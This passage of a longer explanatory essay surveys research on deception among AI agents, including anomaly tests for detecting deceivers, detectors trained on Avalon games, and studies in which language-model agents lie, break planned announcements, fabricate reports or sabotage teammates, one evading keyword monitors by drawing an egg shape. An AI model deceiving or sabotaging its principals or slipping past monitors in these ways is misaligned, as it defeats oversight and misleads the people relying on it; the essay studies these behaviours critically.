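Researchers measure this kind of prediction by depth of mentalising, meaning how many layers of "I think that you think" an agent can handle. In this research's numbering, a level −1 agent reacts to events without any model of other agents. A level-0 agent assumes that others are at level −1 and infers their goals from their actions. A level-1 agent assumes that others are at level 0, so it can consider what they believe about it and change that belief. A level-2 agent expects level-1 agents to try to deceive it in this way.

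Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, give the example of a person who waves to a friend in the street and gets no wave back. The simplest explanation is that the friend did not see them. A deeper one is that the friend saw them and chose to ignore them. An even deeper one is that the friend followed the person there to upset them by pretending not to see them.

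A level-0 target can't consider a level-1 deceiver, which chooses each action for its effect on the target's beliefs, because every agent the target considers possible acts without regard to what the target thinks. To consider such a deceiver, the target would have to model its own reasoning as seen from outside. That would make it a level-2 agent, which a level-3 deceiver could still fool. No agent can avoid this problem by modelling everyone completely, because a complete model of another agent that completely models it would have to contain itself.

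The argument applies to targets that understand others only by simulating them. People often suspect that someone is tricking them without knowing how, and *ℵ-IPOMDP* tries to give limited agents this ability. An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP) is a standard model of agents that reason about one another while seeing only part of the situation. The Hebrew letter aleph stands for the agents missing from the target's list.

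### A deceiver that poses as random

The paper's main test repeats the ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver some of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

The level-0 receiver believes that a sender either makes offers at random or is one of two types of bargainer, one wanting to keep at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. A bargainer starts with an offer close to zero, raises it after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance. The receiver therefore does best to refuse a bargainer's offers until they stop improving, and to accept anything from a random sender, because refusing wouldn't change the next offer.

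A level-1 sender exploits that last part. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is choosing offers at random. The sender then offers very little, and the receiver keeps accepting. On average the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on how much the sender wants, and the receiver never revises that conclusion.

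The receiver has applied Bayes' rule correctly. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often, so any exact series of offers is as probable as any other, and a string of low offers doesn't count against the random type. But if the opening offer is followed by 11 offers of 0.1, the receiver could also calculate the chance that 11 random offers would all be 0.1 or less, which is about seven in a billion. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, as in the case of the teammate that blamed a faulty gripper.

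### What the anomaly test compares

*ℵ-IPOMDP* adds the missing question in two parts. After every round, the receiver simulates 200 games for each type on its list to see what that type might have done so far.

The behaviour part uses gzip, a file-compression program, to compare the sender's offers with the simulated ones. Gzip shrinks repetitive data much more than varied data. The receiver compresses the real series and all the simulated ones, then checks whether the real one shrinks by a typical amount. Eleven identical offers shrink far too much to have come from a random sender. Where each action is independent of the last, a simpler version compares how often each action has occurred with how often it would be expected to.

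The reward part compares the receiver's total earnings with its earnings in the simulated games. A deceiver can vary its offers to look random, but in this game it can't profit without leaving the receiver with less than expected.

Each part has a setting that limits how unusual a result may be. At 0.1, the result must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulations, and at 0.3 between the 30th and 70th. A type that fails either part comes off the list and can't return. Once the list is empty, the receiver concludes that it is facing something it has no model of.

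The receiver then stops basing its actions on beliefs about the sender. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every offer from then on, so neither player earns anything. This is a "grim trigger", a threat of permanent retaliation. Retaliating hurts the receiver too, but a level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows exactly what would set off the retaliation and has a reason to avoid it.

### What the test achieved

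In simulations, deceivers still pretended to play at random, but they had to vary their offers and make some generous ones. At settings of 0.1 for behaviour and 0.3 for reward, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The receiver's own gain was smaller. Without the test, it earned about 0.1 per round from a deceiver. The best settings roughly doubled this when the deceiver aimed to keep at least 0.1. When the deceiver aimed to keep at least 0.5, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only with both settings at their loosest. With either setting tighter, the deceiver could not make acceptable offers at a profit, the alarm soon went off, and both players lost.

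The test also reduced the receiver's earnings when the sender really was random. The receiver should earn about 0.5 per round from such a sender, but earned only about 0.4 even at loose settings. The chance that the receiver would wrongly break off the game was below one half at the loosest settings and close to 100% at strict ones. Many false alarms are inevitable because, by definition, about one genuine result in five lies outside the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the receiver repeats both parts of the test after every round.

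At the loosest settings, using the test gains the receiver at most about 0.1 per round against deceivers and loses it about 0.1 per round with honest random senders, so it would have to meet deceivers about half the time to break even. With 1% deceivers, it would do better without the test. Purely random senders are an extreme case, though, and those with steadier habits should be easier to recognise.

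The second game is zero-sum. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may know which. The column player has to infer it from the row player's choices, because both learn their earnings only at the end. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, which are the column player's losses:

| Row player's choice | Table 1: left, middle, right | Table 2: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
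| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

Suppose that Table 1 is in play. A simple row player would favour the top row, which yields 2 on average. A level-1 row player deceives by opening with the bottom row, so a level-0 column player infers that Table 2 is in play, chooses left to be safe, and loses 4. A level-2 column player recognises the deception and chooses right, winning 2 each time the deceiver plays bottom. The deceiver, in turn, can't understand its losses and attributes them to chance.

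With the anomaly test, the deceiver notices that no column player on its list would keep choosing right. It then switches to maximin, which in Table 1 means choosing the top row, as an honest player would. The column player's best reply is then the middle column, and both get zero. An agent can therefore stop its losses without knowing how its opponent is fooling it.

### What the alarm leaves open

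The alarm signals that none of the agent's explanations fits, but it doesn't supply a better one. In the ultimatum game, the sender underpays the receiver only to keep more for itself. A spiteful sender that made the same offers would also set off the alarm. So would an honest one whose habits the receiver had misjudged or, in the basic version, one that was more generous than expected. *ℵ-IPOMDP* acknowledges that the method can't reason about the deceiver's intentions, and that permanent retaliation is a harsh response to what may be an accident or an error in the receiver's model. It suggests replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence.

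A deceiver that knows the settings can also stay just inside them. In the warehouse, where honest robots drop 10% of their crates, a saboteur that drops 12% would on average pass the 90th percentile of honest robots after about 370 crates. A teammate using Bayes' rule needed 2,200 crates to reach even odds. The percentile limit takes far fewer crates because it requires less evidence, but it also flags many honest robots. If an operator checked 1,000 robots after 370 crates each, and ten were saboteurs, the limit would flag about five saboteurs and 99 honest robots.

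All the players in these tests were simulated. The receivers also knew exactly how each honest type behaves, and their list of possible types was wrong only because of their limited depth of reasoning. *ℵ-IPOMDP* cites earlier research by Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, which found that deceivers thrive when their partners are biased, irrational or slow to adapt. Such partners would also have a poor idea of how honest players behave.

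### Detectors trained on Avalon

Language-model agents argue, and their arguments provide more evidence than crates or offers do. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on arguments from a simplified version of the game Avalon. Three of the five players are good and two are evil. In each round, a team of two or three goes on a quest, and each member secretly passes or fails it. The quest fails if any member fails it. An investigator, who is always good, names suspects after the other four players discuss the result.

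The corpus contains 250 games and 5,000 statements, and language models wrote almost all of it. For each speaker in each round, the researchers' software assigned a level of skill and one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking or accusing the accuser. For every other player, the investigator's written reasoning gives the case for and against them, a level of suspicion, and an account of what they believe. For strong suspects, it also covers what they want others to believe.

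This model's reasoning identified the right pair by the end of 233 of the 250 games (93.2%). The quest results alone identified the pair in only 12 games. In the other 238, guessing at random among the pairs consistent with the results would have been right 28.9% of the time, so most of the information came from the discussion. This discussion may have been more revealing than real conversation, because many of the tactics were available to only one side.

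Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games. They first trained it to imitate the written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right pair and for suspecting evil players more than good ones. The best version also learned to label each speaker's tactic. It named exactly the right pair in 18 of the 25 remaining games, as did Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12.

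The model did notably well to keep up with much larger ones, but 25 games is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 25 (72%) is about 52% to 86%. The best version was also one of several, and it was trained only once. A similar version that did not label tactics averaged 64% over three training runs.

The researchers also tried the detectors on 20 games between people, who played six to a table with special roles that the training games had lacked. The table gives the number of games in which each model named exactly the right pair:

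| Model | Generated games, out of 25 | Human games, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector | 18 | 7 |
| Same model untrained, same prompt | 12 | 4 |
| Same model untrained, prompt without tactics | 6 | 8 |

Every trained detector did better than the untrained model at judging human games round by round, mainly because it missed fewer evil players. On final verdicts, the best detector beat the untrained model given the same prompt, but the untrained model did slightly better than both of these results when its prompt left out the tactics. A random guess would have been right in two games out of 20, so all three results reflected some information from what people said, but training on generated dialogue did not reliably improve the final verdicts.

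### When nobody knows how many traitors there are

Every game in the corpus has exactly two traitors among the investigator's four companions. Half of the candidates are therefore traitors, so the detector doesn't face a low base rate. A test with 90% detection and 10% false alarms would be right about 90% of the players it flagged. Because the number of traitors is fixed, clearing one player also raises the probability that each of the others is a traitor, and "nobody" is never the correct answer. If each of four teammates independently had a 1% chance of being a saboteur, 96% of teams would have no saboteur, and a detector that always named two would accuse two innocent people in each of those teams.

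The rules also exclude error and self-interest as explanations for a failure. Good players in AVCORP always pass the quest, so a failed quest proves that a traitor was on it, whereas a dropped crate doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. No player in these games secretly pursues self-interest, as the selfish Doctors did in Fauchard and colleagues' Werewolf games while their public talk hid their objectives. A detector trained on AVCORP has learned to identify the traitors when there are known to be two, but an operator usually needs to know first whether there are any.

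Xie and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation by studying teams of language-model agents working together on tasks. They planted agents that undermined the work while hiding their intentions, and found that these agents easily evaded existing defences. Their own detector, which questioned agents and monitored their behaviour, identified malicious agents across several kinds of attack and team structure. A high detection rate on teams with a planted saboteur is encouraging, but the detector's usefulness in everyday work would depend on how often it wrongly flagged honest members as malicious.

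### What suspicion costs

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which language-model agents had to work together while suspecting one another. It took place in the AI Village, a public project in which 12 agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue common goals. The agents were building a role-playing video game. Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 spent the day trying to slip references to eggs into the video game undetected. Agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next morning.

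GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to have found the word "egg" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of its scripts. The others agreed and unanimously voted GPT-5 out. GPT-5 apologised, although it had never been a saboteur.

GPT-5 had a one in six chance of being a saboteur, so it was reasonable to check it. The blank spaces barely changed that probability, because someone who searches a script for long enough can probably find such a pattern whoever wrote it. The unanimous vote also added little evidence, since the others were following one accuser and had not reached the conclusion independently.

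Other agents came under suspicion because they made mistakes. Gemini 2.5 bungled a code review and DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated a die roll, and Tekofsky reports that more capable agents could mistake such incompetence for sabotage. Some real saboteurs were clumsy too. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, announced its plan in the group chat. The agents caught four saboteurs in all, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got an egg past them on their second attempt. The agents had built monitors that scanned new code for egg-related words, so Opus 4.6 drew the shape of an egg instead. This evidence covers only a few days of one informal game in which agents had unequal chances to play saboteur, but it includes both kinds of error, since the group excluded an innocent agent and missed two guilty ones.

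Deeper reasoning does not necessarily prevent such mistakes. Alon and colleagues simulated ultimatum games between agents that reasoned at different depths. Agents that expected sophisticated opponents were harder to exploit, but when they met a simple and sincere partner, they read trickery into its offers, overreacted and earned less. In the strict version of the hierarchy, each agent models others as exactly one level below itself, which is largely why deep reasoners make this mistake and shallow ones miss deception. The researchers suggest that some human paranoia may likewise come from too much reasoning about other minds, rather than too little, as is usually assumed.

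Suspicion can also stop honest agents from conveying information. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes a simulated market in which a buyer misleads the seller about its tastes by pretending to prefer the item it wants less. A seller that can reason about this trick learns to ignore buyers' choices. This protects the seller, but an honest buyer can no longer show what it wants by choosing it.

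General warnings can have a similar effect. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre et al., 2025) tested ways to stop malicious instructions from spreading through a team of language-model agents. Giving the agents general safety instructions or planted memories of handling such attacks safely reduced the spread, but both methods also tended to make the team worse at working together.

The harm from a false accusation depends on what the accuser does next. Suppose each of the nine saboteurs among the 108 robots that the earlier test flagged would go on to do damage worth 50. Inspecting a robot costs 1, so inspecting all 108 costs 108 and can prevent damage worth 450. Scrapping an honest robot costs 20, so scrapping all the flagged robots would waste 1,980 to prevent the same damage. The operator should inspect every flagged robot but shouldn't scrap any of them on the test result alone.

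## How machine deception compares with human deception

A person who sabotages a warehouse job while posing as a loyal worker normally knows what she is doing. She has some idea of what her colleagues believe, tries to keep them mistaken, and may feel guilty. The crate robot can leave the same record of careful stacking and occasional drops. Whether it deceives in the same sense depends on which parts of the human case are essential to deception.

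### What has to lie behind misleading behaviour

The most demanding view of deception requires a mind that intends to deceive. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) also requires a model of the target's mind and, like Sarkadi's later definition, an ulterior goal. On this view, an agent that acts at random has not deceived someone who happens to draw a false conclusion from its actions.

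Their design shows how a machine could meet these conditions fairly literally. Before answering a question, the deceiver tries each possible answer on its model of the questioner and looks for one that would lead to the intended conclusion. It then estimates its chance of success by multiplying its estimate of the questioner's trust by its confidence in the model. With values of 0.8 and 0.7, the result is 0.56. That is enough for a "reckless" deceiver, whose threshold is 0.25, but not for a "cautious" one, whose threshold is 0.75.

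Biologists use the word "deception" even when nobody knows whether the animal intends anything. Females of some firefly species answer the flashes of males of other species, as a willing mate would, and eat the males that come. On a functional account, such as the one Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte proposed in 2018, this is deception because the signal evolved by fooling earlier males, which makes misleading them its function. Training can give a machine's behaviour a function in the same way. If a robot learned to stack carefully because a monitor removed it whenever it looked disloyal, its careful stacking has the function of misleading the monitor, which it would not have if the robot had learned the habit because finished stacks earned a reward.

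Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell took a third approach in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017). They treat an ulterior motive as what matters in deception. An agent has such a motive when some other goal overrides its standing norms, such as being truthful and informative. Their account covers misleading truths as well as lies.

The accounts give different verdicts on machines:

| | It means to deceive | The behaviour exists because it misleads | A goal overrides its norms |
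|---|---|---|---|
| A policy trained to conceal its side | doubtful | yes | no |
| A model instructed to sabotage its team | probably | only through the instruction | depends on the setting |
| A model that misleads unprompted | open | depends on its training | yes, if it has a norm of honesty |

The red players in Aitchison and colleagues' rescue game follow a trained policy, shaped partly by a bonus for misleading others. They needed an estimate of others' beliefs only during training, so the finished policy may contain no model of anyone's mind. They also never had a norm of honesty that a goal would have to override.

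Fauchard and colleagues' malevolent Werewolf players acted on instructions, but they could still have intended to deceive, as a spy under orders does. Their training had not specifically rewarded them for fooling villagers, so their deception gets its function from the experimenter's purpose. Whether a goal overrode their norm of honesty depends on whether that norm applies in a game of Werewolf.

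The functional account of deception is the easiest to apply to machines because it can be used without deciding whether they have minds. However, applying it requires knowing how training shaped the behaviour, which outsiders rarely do.

### Misleading without instructions

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, avoid that difficulty by using a looser test from work on animal signals, under which a message is deceptive if it is false and the sender could benefit from misleading the receiver. They had eight language models play simple two-player games. The model chose A or B, then sent a message in its own words to the other player, who chose next. The instructions did not suggest lying. A human rater who did not know the conditions recorded what the model stated or implied about its choice in each message.

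Each model played 144 times per condition, which makes 1,152 games for all eight together:

| Condition | Messages that misstated the model's choice |
|---|---|
| Competitive game | 217 (19%) |
| The same, with a reminder that lying is wrong | 108 (9%) |
| The same, but the other player has already chosen | 50 (4%) |
| Game in which both players can get their best result | 172 (15%) |
| Game in which every payoff is zero | 64 (6%) |

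A false message could not help a model if the other player had already chosen or if nothing was at stake. The 4% to 6% in those conditions is therefore probably plain error, which would not explain most of the 19% in the competitive game. The models misled more when misleading could make a difference, which is close to the test of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed. The 15% in the cooperative game is harder to explain, since both players could get their best result there by telling the truth.

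These models, all from 2024 or earlier, differed greatly in how often they deceived. Llama 3 70B misstated its choice 71 times in the competitive game, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Taylor and Bergen found that models with higher scores on a mathematics benchmark tended to deceive more, but only seven models had scores available for this comparison.

### Plans written before the announcement

Evidence that a person planned a deception in advance usually settles whether they intended it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, looked for such evidence by dividing each round of a game into three stages. Five agents each wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then secretly chose what to do. They played ten rounds and saw everyone's choices after each. The researchers counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent had already planned to do something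 other than what it announced.

One of the six games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish is worth $5 to the person who eats it and adds $2 to the bill, and an expensive one is worth $10 and adds $8. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $3. If one orders the expensive dish, that person gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each. If all five order the expensive dish, each gains $2.

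The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model. Brackets show the share of those breaches that were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (99.9%) | 98.4% (99.8%) | 26.7% (98.1%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92.2%) | 87.6% (94.6%) | 19.8% (91.9%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 65.7% (87.0%) | 61.9% (44.4%) |
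| Weakest Link | 15.3% (75.8%) | 25.0% (75.2%) | 0% |

No model was simply honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 did what it announced every time in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on the member who works least, but broke most of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice. When GPT-5.2 broke its word in that game, it had rarely planned to. It seems to have announced its real plan and then backed out, as a person might after hearing that others had volunteered.

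Agents can have a high rate of planned breaches without exploiting one another. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents ended up ordering the expensive dish and earning $2 each. Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but then ordered the cheap one, so they earned $2.99 on average. Their false announcements were planned, but made them look greedier than they were. They don't seem to have gained anything from that, so even Taylor and Bergen's loose test may not count it as deception.

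The instructions also encouraged this kind of planning by telling agents to maximize their own outcome and asking them separately what they planned to do and what they would say in public. The experiment shows that these models can plan and make a false announcement, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so without being asked for a plan.

### Promises made by someone else

The same research group found little sign of premeditation when models had no planning stage. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models a single round of the same six games. The models broke their announced commitments in 56.6% of cases. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.1, to examine the reasoning behind 20,428 of these breaches. Most models usually either left the announcement out of their reasoning or mentioned it without acknowledging that their action contradicted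 it.

However, the models had not made these promises. The researchers assigned each announcement and told the model it was its own, so that every model would face the same choices. A new manager who ignores her predecessor's promise may be behaving badly, but she didn't make the promise to mislead anyone. The 56.6% therefore measures how readily models depart from a stated commitment, but it can't show that they intended to deceive when the promise was made.

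The missing acknowledgements are also weak evidence that the models were unaware of breaking a promise. The instructions asked only for "brief reasoning", and a person explaining a choice in two sentences might leave out the promise too. The models also broke promises more often when they could gain without harming the group (72.9% of the time) than when their gain came at the group's expense (38.4%).

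### Loyal agents and false reports

The most surprising result comes from a simulation without payoffs or required announcements, in which agents with a shared goal appeared to deceive more often than rivals. Shi, Zhang and colleagues report in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* that agents who all wanted to keep a settlement alive deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents who each wanted to collect the most resources and 19.31% for a mixed group.

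*The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis by Shi (2026), describes the simulation, in which four GPT-5.4 agents explored four regions for ten rounds while the settlement used up one unit of food and one of water per round. An agent could see only the region it was in. Each round, it wrote a private plan and could send one public and one private message. It then moved, gathered supplies, delivered them or stayed put.

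A program compared every report with a log of what its sender had seen. If an agent described a region it had never visited, the program labelled the message a fabrication, even if the description was true. For example, if one agent finds five units of gold in the mines and tells a second, who passes the news on without visiting the mines, the second agent's message counts as deceptive. Shi acknowledges this and says that the rates measure "misrepresentation relative to personal observation".

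This matters most for the loyal agents, who sent 0.86 messages per turn, compared with 0.41 for the competitive agents, and so probably had more news to pass on. There would be more to repeat in later rounds, and the share of fabrications among loyal agents did rise from 15.3% in the first round to 31.8% in the last. But relayed news can't explain the fabrications in the first round, when nobody had yet heard from anyone else. In a run with a smaller model, an agent in a forest with no water reported on its first turn that it had found three units of water there. Some of the false reports were therefore actual fabrications, but the study doesn't show how many.

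A language model also read each plan and judged whether the agent had intended the kind of deception it then carried out. The table gives shares of all turns. The middle column of figures is derived from the thesis's breakdown of planned deception.

| Agents' goals | Planned deception | Planned, with a deceptive message | Unplanned deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| All want the settlement to survive | 4.75% | 1.8% | 20.10% |
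| Mixed | 10.15% | 1.5% | 12.20% |
| All want the most resources | 24.65% | 1.8% | 6.15% |

Planned deception was about equally rare in all three groups of agents if only turns with a deceptive message count. Competitive agents appear to plan deception five times as often as loyal ones almost entirely because the count also includes agents that planned to withhold something and then sent no message. Silence can deceive when others have reason to expect a report, as when the engineer leaves the copied files out of hers. Here messages were optional, so a silent agent may have left the others ignorant without misleading them.

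The researchers say that no instruction referred to deception or strategy. But the instructions told agents to consider what was "in your interest to share or keep private" and to plan what they would and would not share. One would expect planned silence from a competitive agent that took this advice. The exact rates are also uncertain, because an appendix to the thesis gives the rate of planned deception among competitive GPT-5.4 agents as 42.35% instead of 24.65%.

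Shi describes the loyal agents' false reports as "reactive confabulation", meaning that the agents filled gaps with plausible inventions. This is a serious fault in a scout, but it isn't deception on any of the accounts above, because the loyal agents gained nothing by misleading one another and seldom mentioned doing so in their plans. A settlement that could not rely on its scouts' reports for this reason would benefit more from checking sources than from searching for traitors.

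### Whether written reasoning is evidence of intention

All these studies infer intention from text that a model wrote about itself. Shi and colleagues warn that a model's stated plans may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour. People's accounts of their own behaviour have a similar weakness. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as the reason.

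A written plan can still guide what an agent does, whether or not it accurately reports the agent's reasoning. This could have happened in the repeated games, where each agent reread its plan before making its announcement and before choosing its action. An experimenter could test this by changing the plan before the agent rereads it. If the action changes to match, the plan is functioning as an intention.

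Experiments of this kind are much easier with machines than with people, because a researcher can restart a model from the same point hundreds of times with one fact changed. Researchers can't rerun a suspected embezzler's past to see whether he would still have flattered the auditor if no audit had been due. Taylor and Bergen's change in the order of play is a simple version of such a test, and it is better evidence of intention than a plan that merely contains the word "deceive".

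Studies of this kind also depend on correct records. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked 1,855 interactions from an earlier study of seven models. Some models had returned empty answers after hitting a length limit, and the software had silently replaced these with fixed moves. The error invalidated the whole published profile of one model, Kimi K2, because its apparent strategy came partly from those replacements.

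### Modelling other minds

People deceive with the help of theory of mind. In a common test of it, children hear a story in which Sally hides a marble and leaves, then Anne moves it, and they have to say where Sally will look. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), researchers first tested language models with adaptations of such tasks, and models have had difficulty when their own best action depends on what others believe. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which every model tested scored at least 11% below people. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

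Two people from the same culture usually have similar ideas of what a promise is, but agents built by different companies may not, and a test score could miss this difference. When Shi and colleagues placed one Llama agent among four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, Llama averaged only $0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, as if an announcement were a commitment, but the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish anyway. Llama's trust rating for the Claude agents nevertheless rose from 2.08 to 3.27 out of 5 between the first and second halves of the game. Shi and colleagues attribute the rise to the Claude agents' announcements becoming more accurate as the game went on, which Llama treated as a sign of goodwill. People also mistake accuracy for goodwill.

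A saboteur that hides behind ordinary play needs less theory of mind than a liar. A liar has to find a story that fits what a particular listener already believes. The saboteur can mislead teammates it knows nothing about by copying an honest player. It has to model their beliefs only when deciding how far it can depart from honest behaviour before they notice.

### Choosing the deceiver's part

Most hidden-role experiments assign the deceptive role, but *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) let models choose it. At the start of each mission, five players secretly decided whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperators earned points by helping the mission and identifying defectors, while defectors earned a bonus for sabotaging it undetected. The cards gave defectors some cover, because even five players cooperating as well as possible had about a 9% chance of playing three harmful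 cards through bad luck.

The same rules appeared under ten themes, including a fantasy quest, an insurance company and a police force. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. On average they chose to defect about 28% of the time, but the models differed widely:

| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Policing | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 1% | 14% | 12% |
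| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 0% | 88% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to act unethically, but the evidence supports a narrower claim, because the researchers set the rewards to make both roles attractive and the models were playing for points. Defecting was also not always the less ethical choice. In a theme about criminals, the cooperators carried out the crime and the defector worked with the police. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected in 26% of those missions, more often than in any other theme.

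Claude chose the deceptive role least often but was the best at it when it did. Models that were better at identifying defectors were also better at sabotage, perhaps because both tasks draw on the same ability to work out what others will infer.

### Vague answers and outward signs

Interpersonal deception theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon published in 1996, treats deception as an exchange in which each side adjusts to the other. A deceiver can falsify (say something untrue), conceal (leave something out) or equivocate (answer vaguely), and adapts if the listener seems suspicious. The effort of keeping a story straight can make the deceiver give something away.

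In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger applied these categories to 1,100 games of Among Us between agents based on Llama 3.2. They classified 91.2% of deceptive statements as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. In a typical evasion, an agent said it had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened. None of the three tactics reliably helped the impostors win. Most models in LieCraft also seldom told outright lies, relying instead on influencing others or shifting blame.

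Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion, as the theory would predict. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections also have more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind. Equivocation was also the most common label for statements by crewmates, who have little choice but to be vague when they saw nothing, so vagueness did not distinguish impostors from crewmates.

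Impostors made statements of fact, including denials and explanations, more often than crewmates did, which might help identify them. Nearly everything either side said was a suggestion or request, such as proposing where to go next. Statements of fact made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. If one player in five is an impostor, hearing a player make a statement of fact raises the probability that they are the impostor from 20% to 46%. But these statements were rare even among impostors, and the model that sorted the statements gave the same label in three separate runs only 40.9% of the time.

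Human liars don't give themselves away much either. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined the research on 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had little or no connection with lying. Liars gave somewhat fewer details and told less plausible stories, but they did not avoid eye contact more than honest people. But in a survey published in 2006, people in 58 countries most often named averted eyes as the sign of a liar. This helps explain why people do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths.

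Unlike human deceivers, machines have no face or voice to control unless someone gives them one, but they often leave better records. An investigator may have a log of everything an agent saw, and can then check its report against what it knew when it wrote it. Copies of one model also tend to share habits, so what an investigator learns about one can apply to thousands, whereas knowing one embezzler well is little help with the next. In the games that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited, models bluffed in 11% to 73% of their opportunities, depending on the model. A model's usual rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic solutions they tried.

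### Norms of honesty

Many people tell the truth even when a lie would earn them money and nobody could find out. In a 2013 experiment by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, people rolled a die in private and received money according to the number they reported. The researchers estimated from the pattern of reports that about 39% were honest and about 20% lied as much as they could, as a purely selfish player would.

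Some language models also give up gains that deception would bring, as if they followed a norm against it. Olson and colleagues tested this indirectly by editing open models to weaken their tendency to refuse requests. The edited Gemma and DeepSeek models chose the deceptive role much more often, though Qwen and Llama changed less. The edited models also lied more directly and achieved their goals less often. Training a model to refuse some requests may therefore also restrain it from deceiving without being asked to.

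A machine's norms seem to depend more on wording than a person's do. A one-line reminder that lying is wrong halved the number of false messages in Taylor and Bergen's competitive game. Psychologists once reported a similar effect in people, who cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but in 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found no effect. If a model's honesty is that sensitive to one sentence, a different sentence can presumably weaken it too. A single sentence immediately turned Fauchard and colleagues' loyal villagers into traitors, whereas recruiting a human traitor usually takes money, grievance or time.

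### The objection that the model is playing a part

An actor playing Iago lies to Othello without deceiving anybody, and one could say the same of a model playing Werewolf. Olson and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, using the historian Johan Huizinga's idea of a "magic circle", within which a game's rules suspend ordinary obligations. A model that recognises a game may behave in ways that it would not elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices fit this, since it defected in 24% of fantasy missions but hardly ever in missions about finance, hospitals and insurance.

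Playing the werewolf in Werewolf differs from playing Iago on stage in one way, because the other players are actually deceived. The actor playing Othello has read the play, but the villagers don't know who the werewolf is, so they form false beliefs and vote on them. As in poker, they are deceived even though they agreed to play.

The objection is much stronger against predictions about ordinary work. A model's willingness to deceive in Werewolf is poor evidence that it would deceive an employer, just as bluffing at poker is poor evidence that a person would falsify accounts. LieCraft's realistic themes reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the models still read a set of rules and played for points. The results are also mixed. Gemma 3 27B chose the deceptive role far more often in the policing theme than in the fantasy one, so a more serious setting did not make it more honest.

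Playing a part can also do real damage. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that everything a conversational model says is best understood as role play, but added that a model with access to tools could do as much harm playing a threatened person as a real threatened person could. Similarly, a robot that drops crates while playing a saboteur still breaks them. Its operator needs to know what would start or end the role, which is roughly what she would want to know about a human saboteur's motives.

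### The objection that human words mislead

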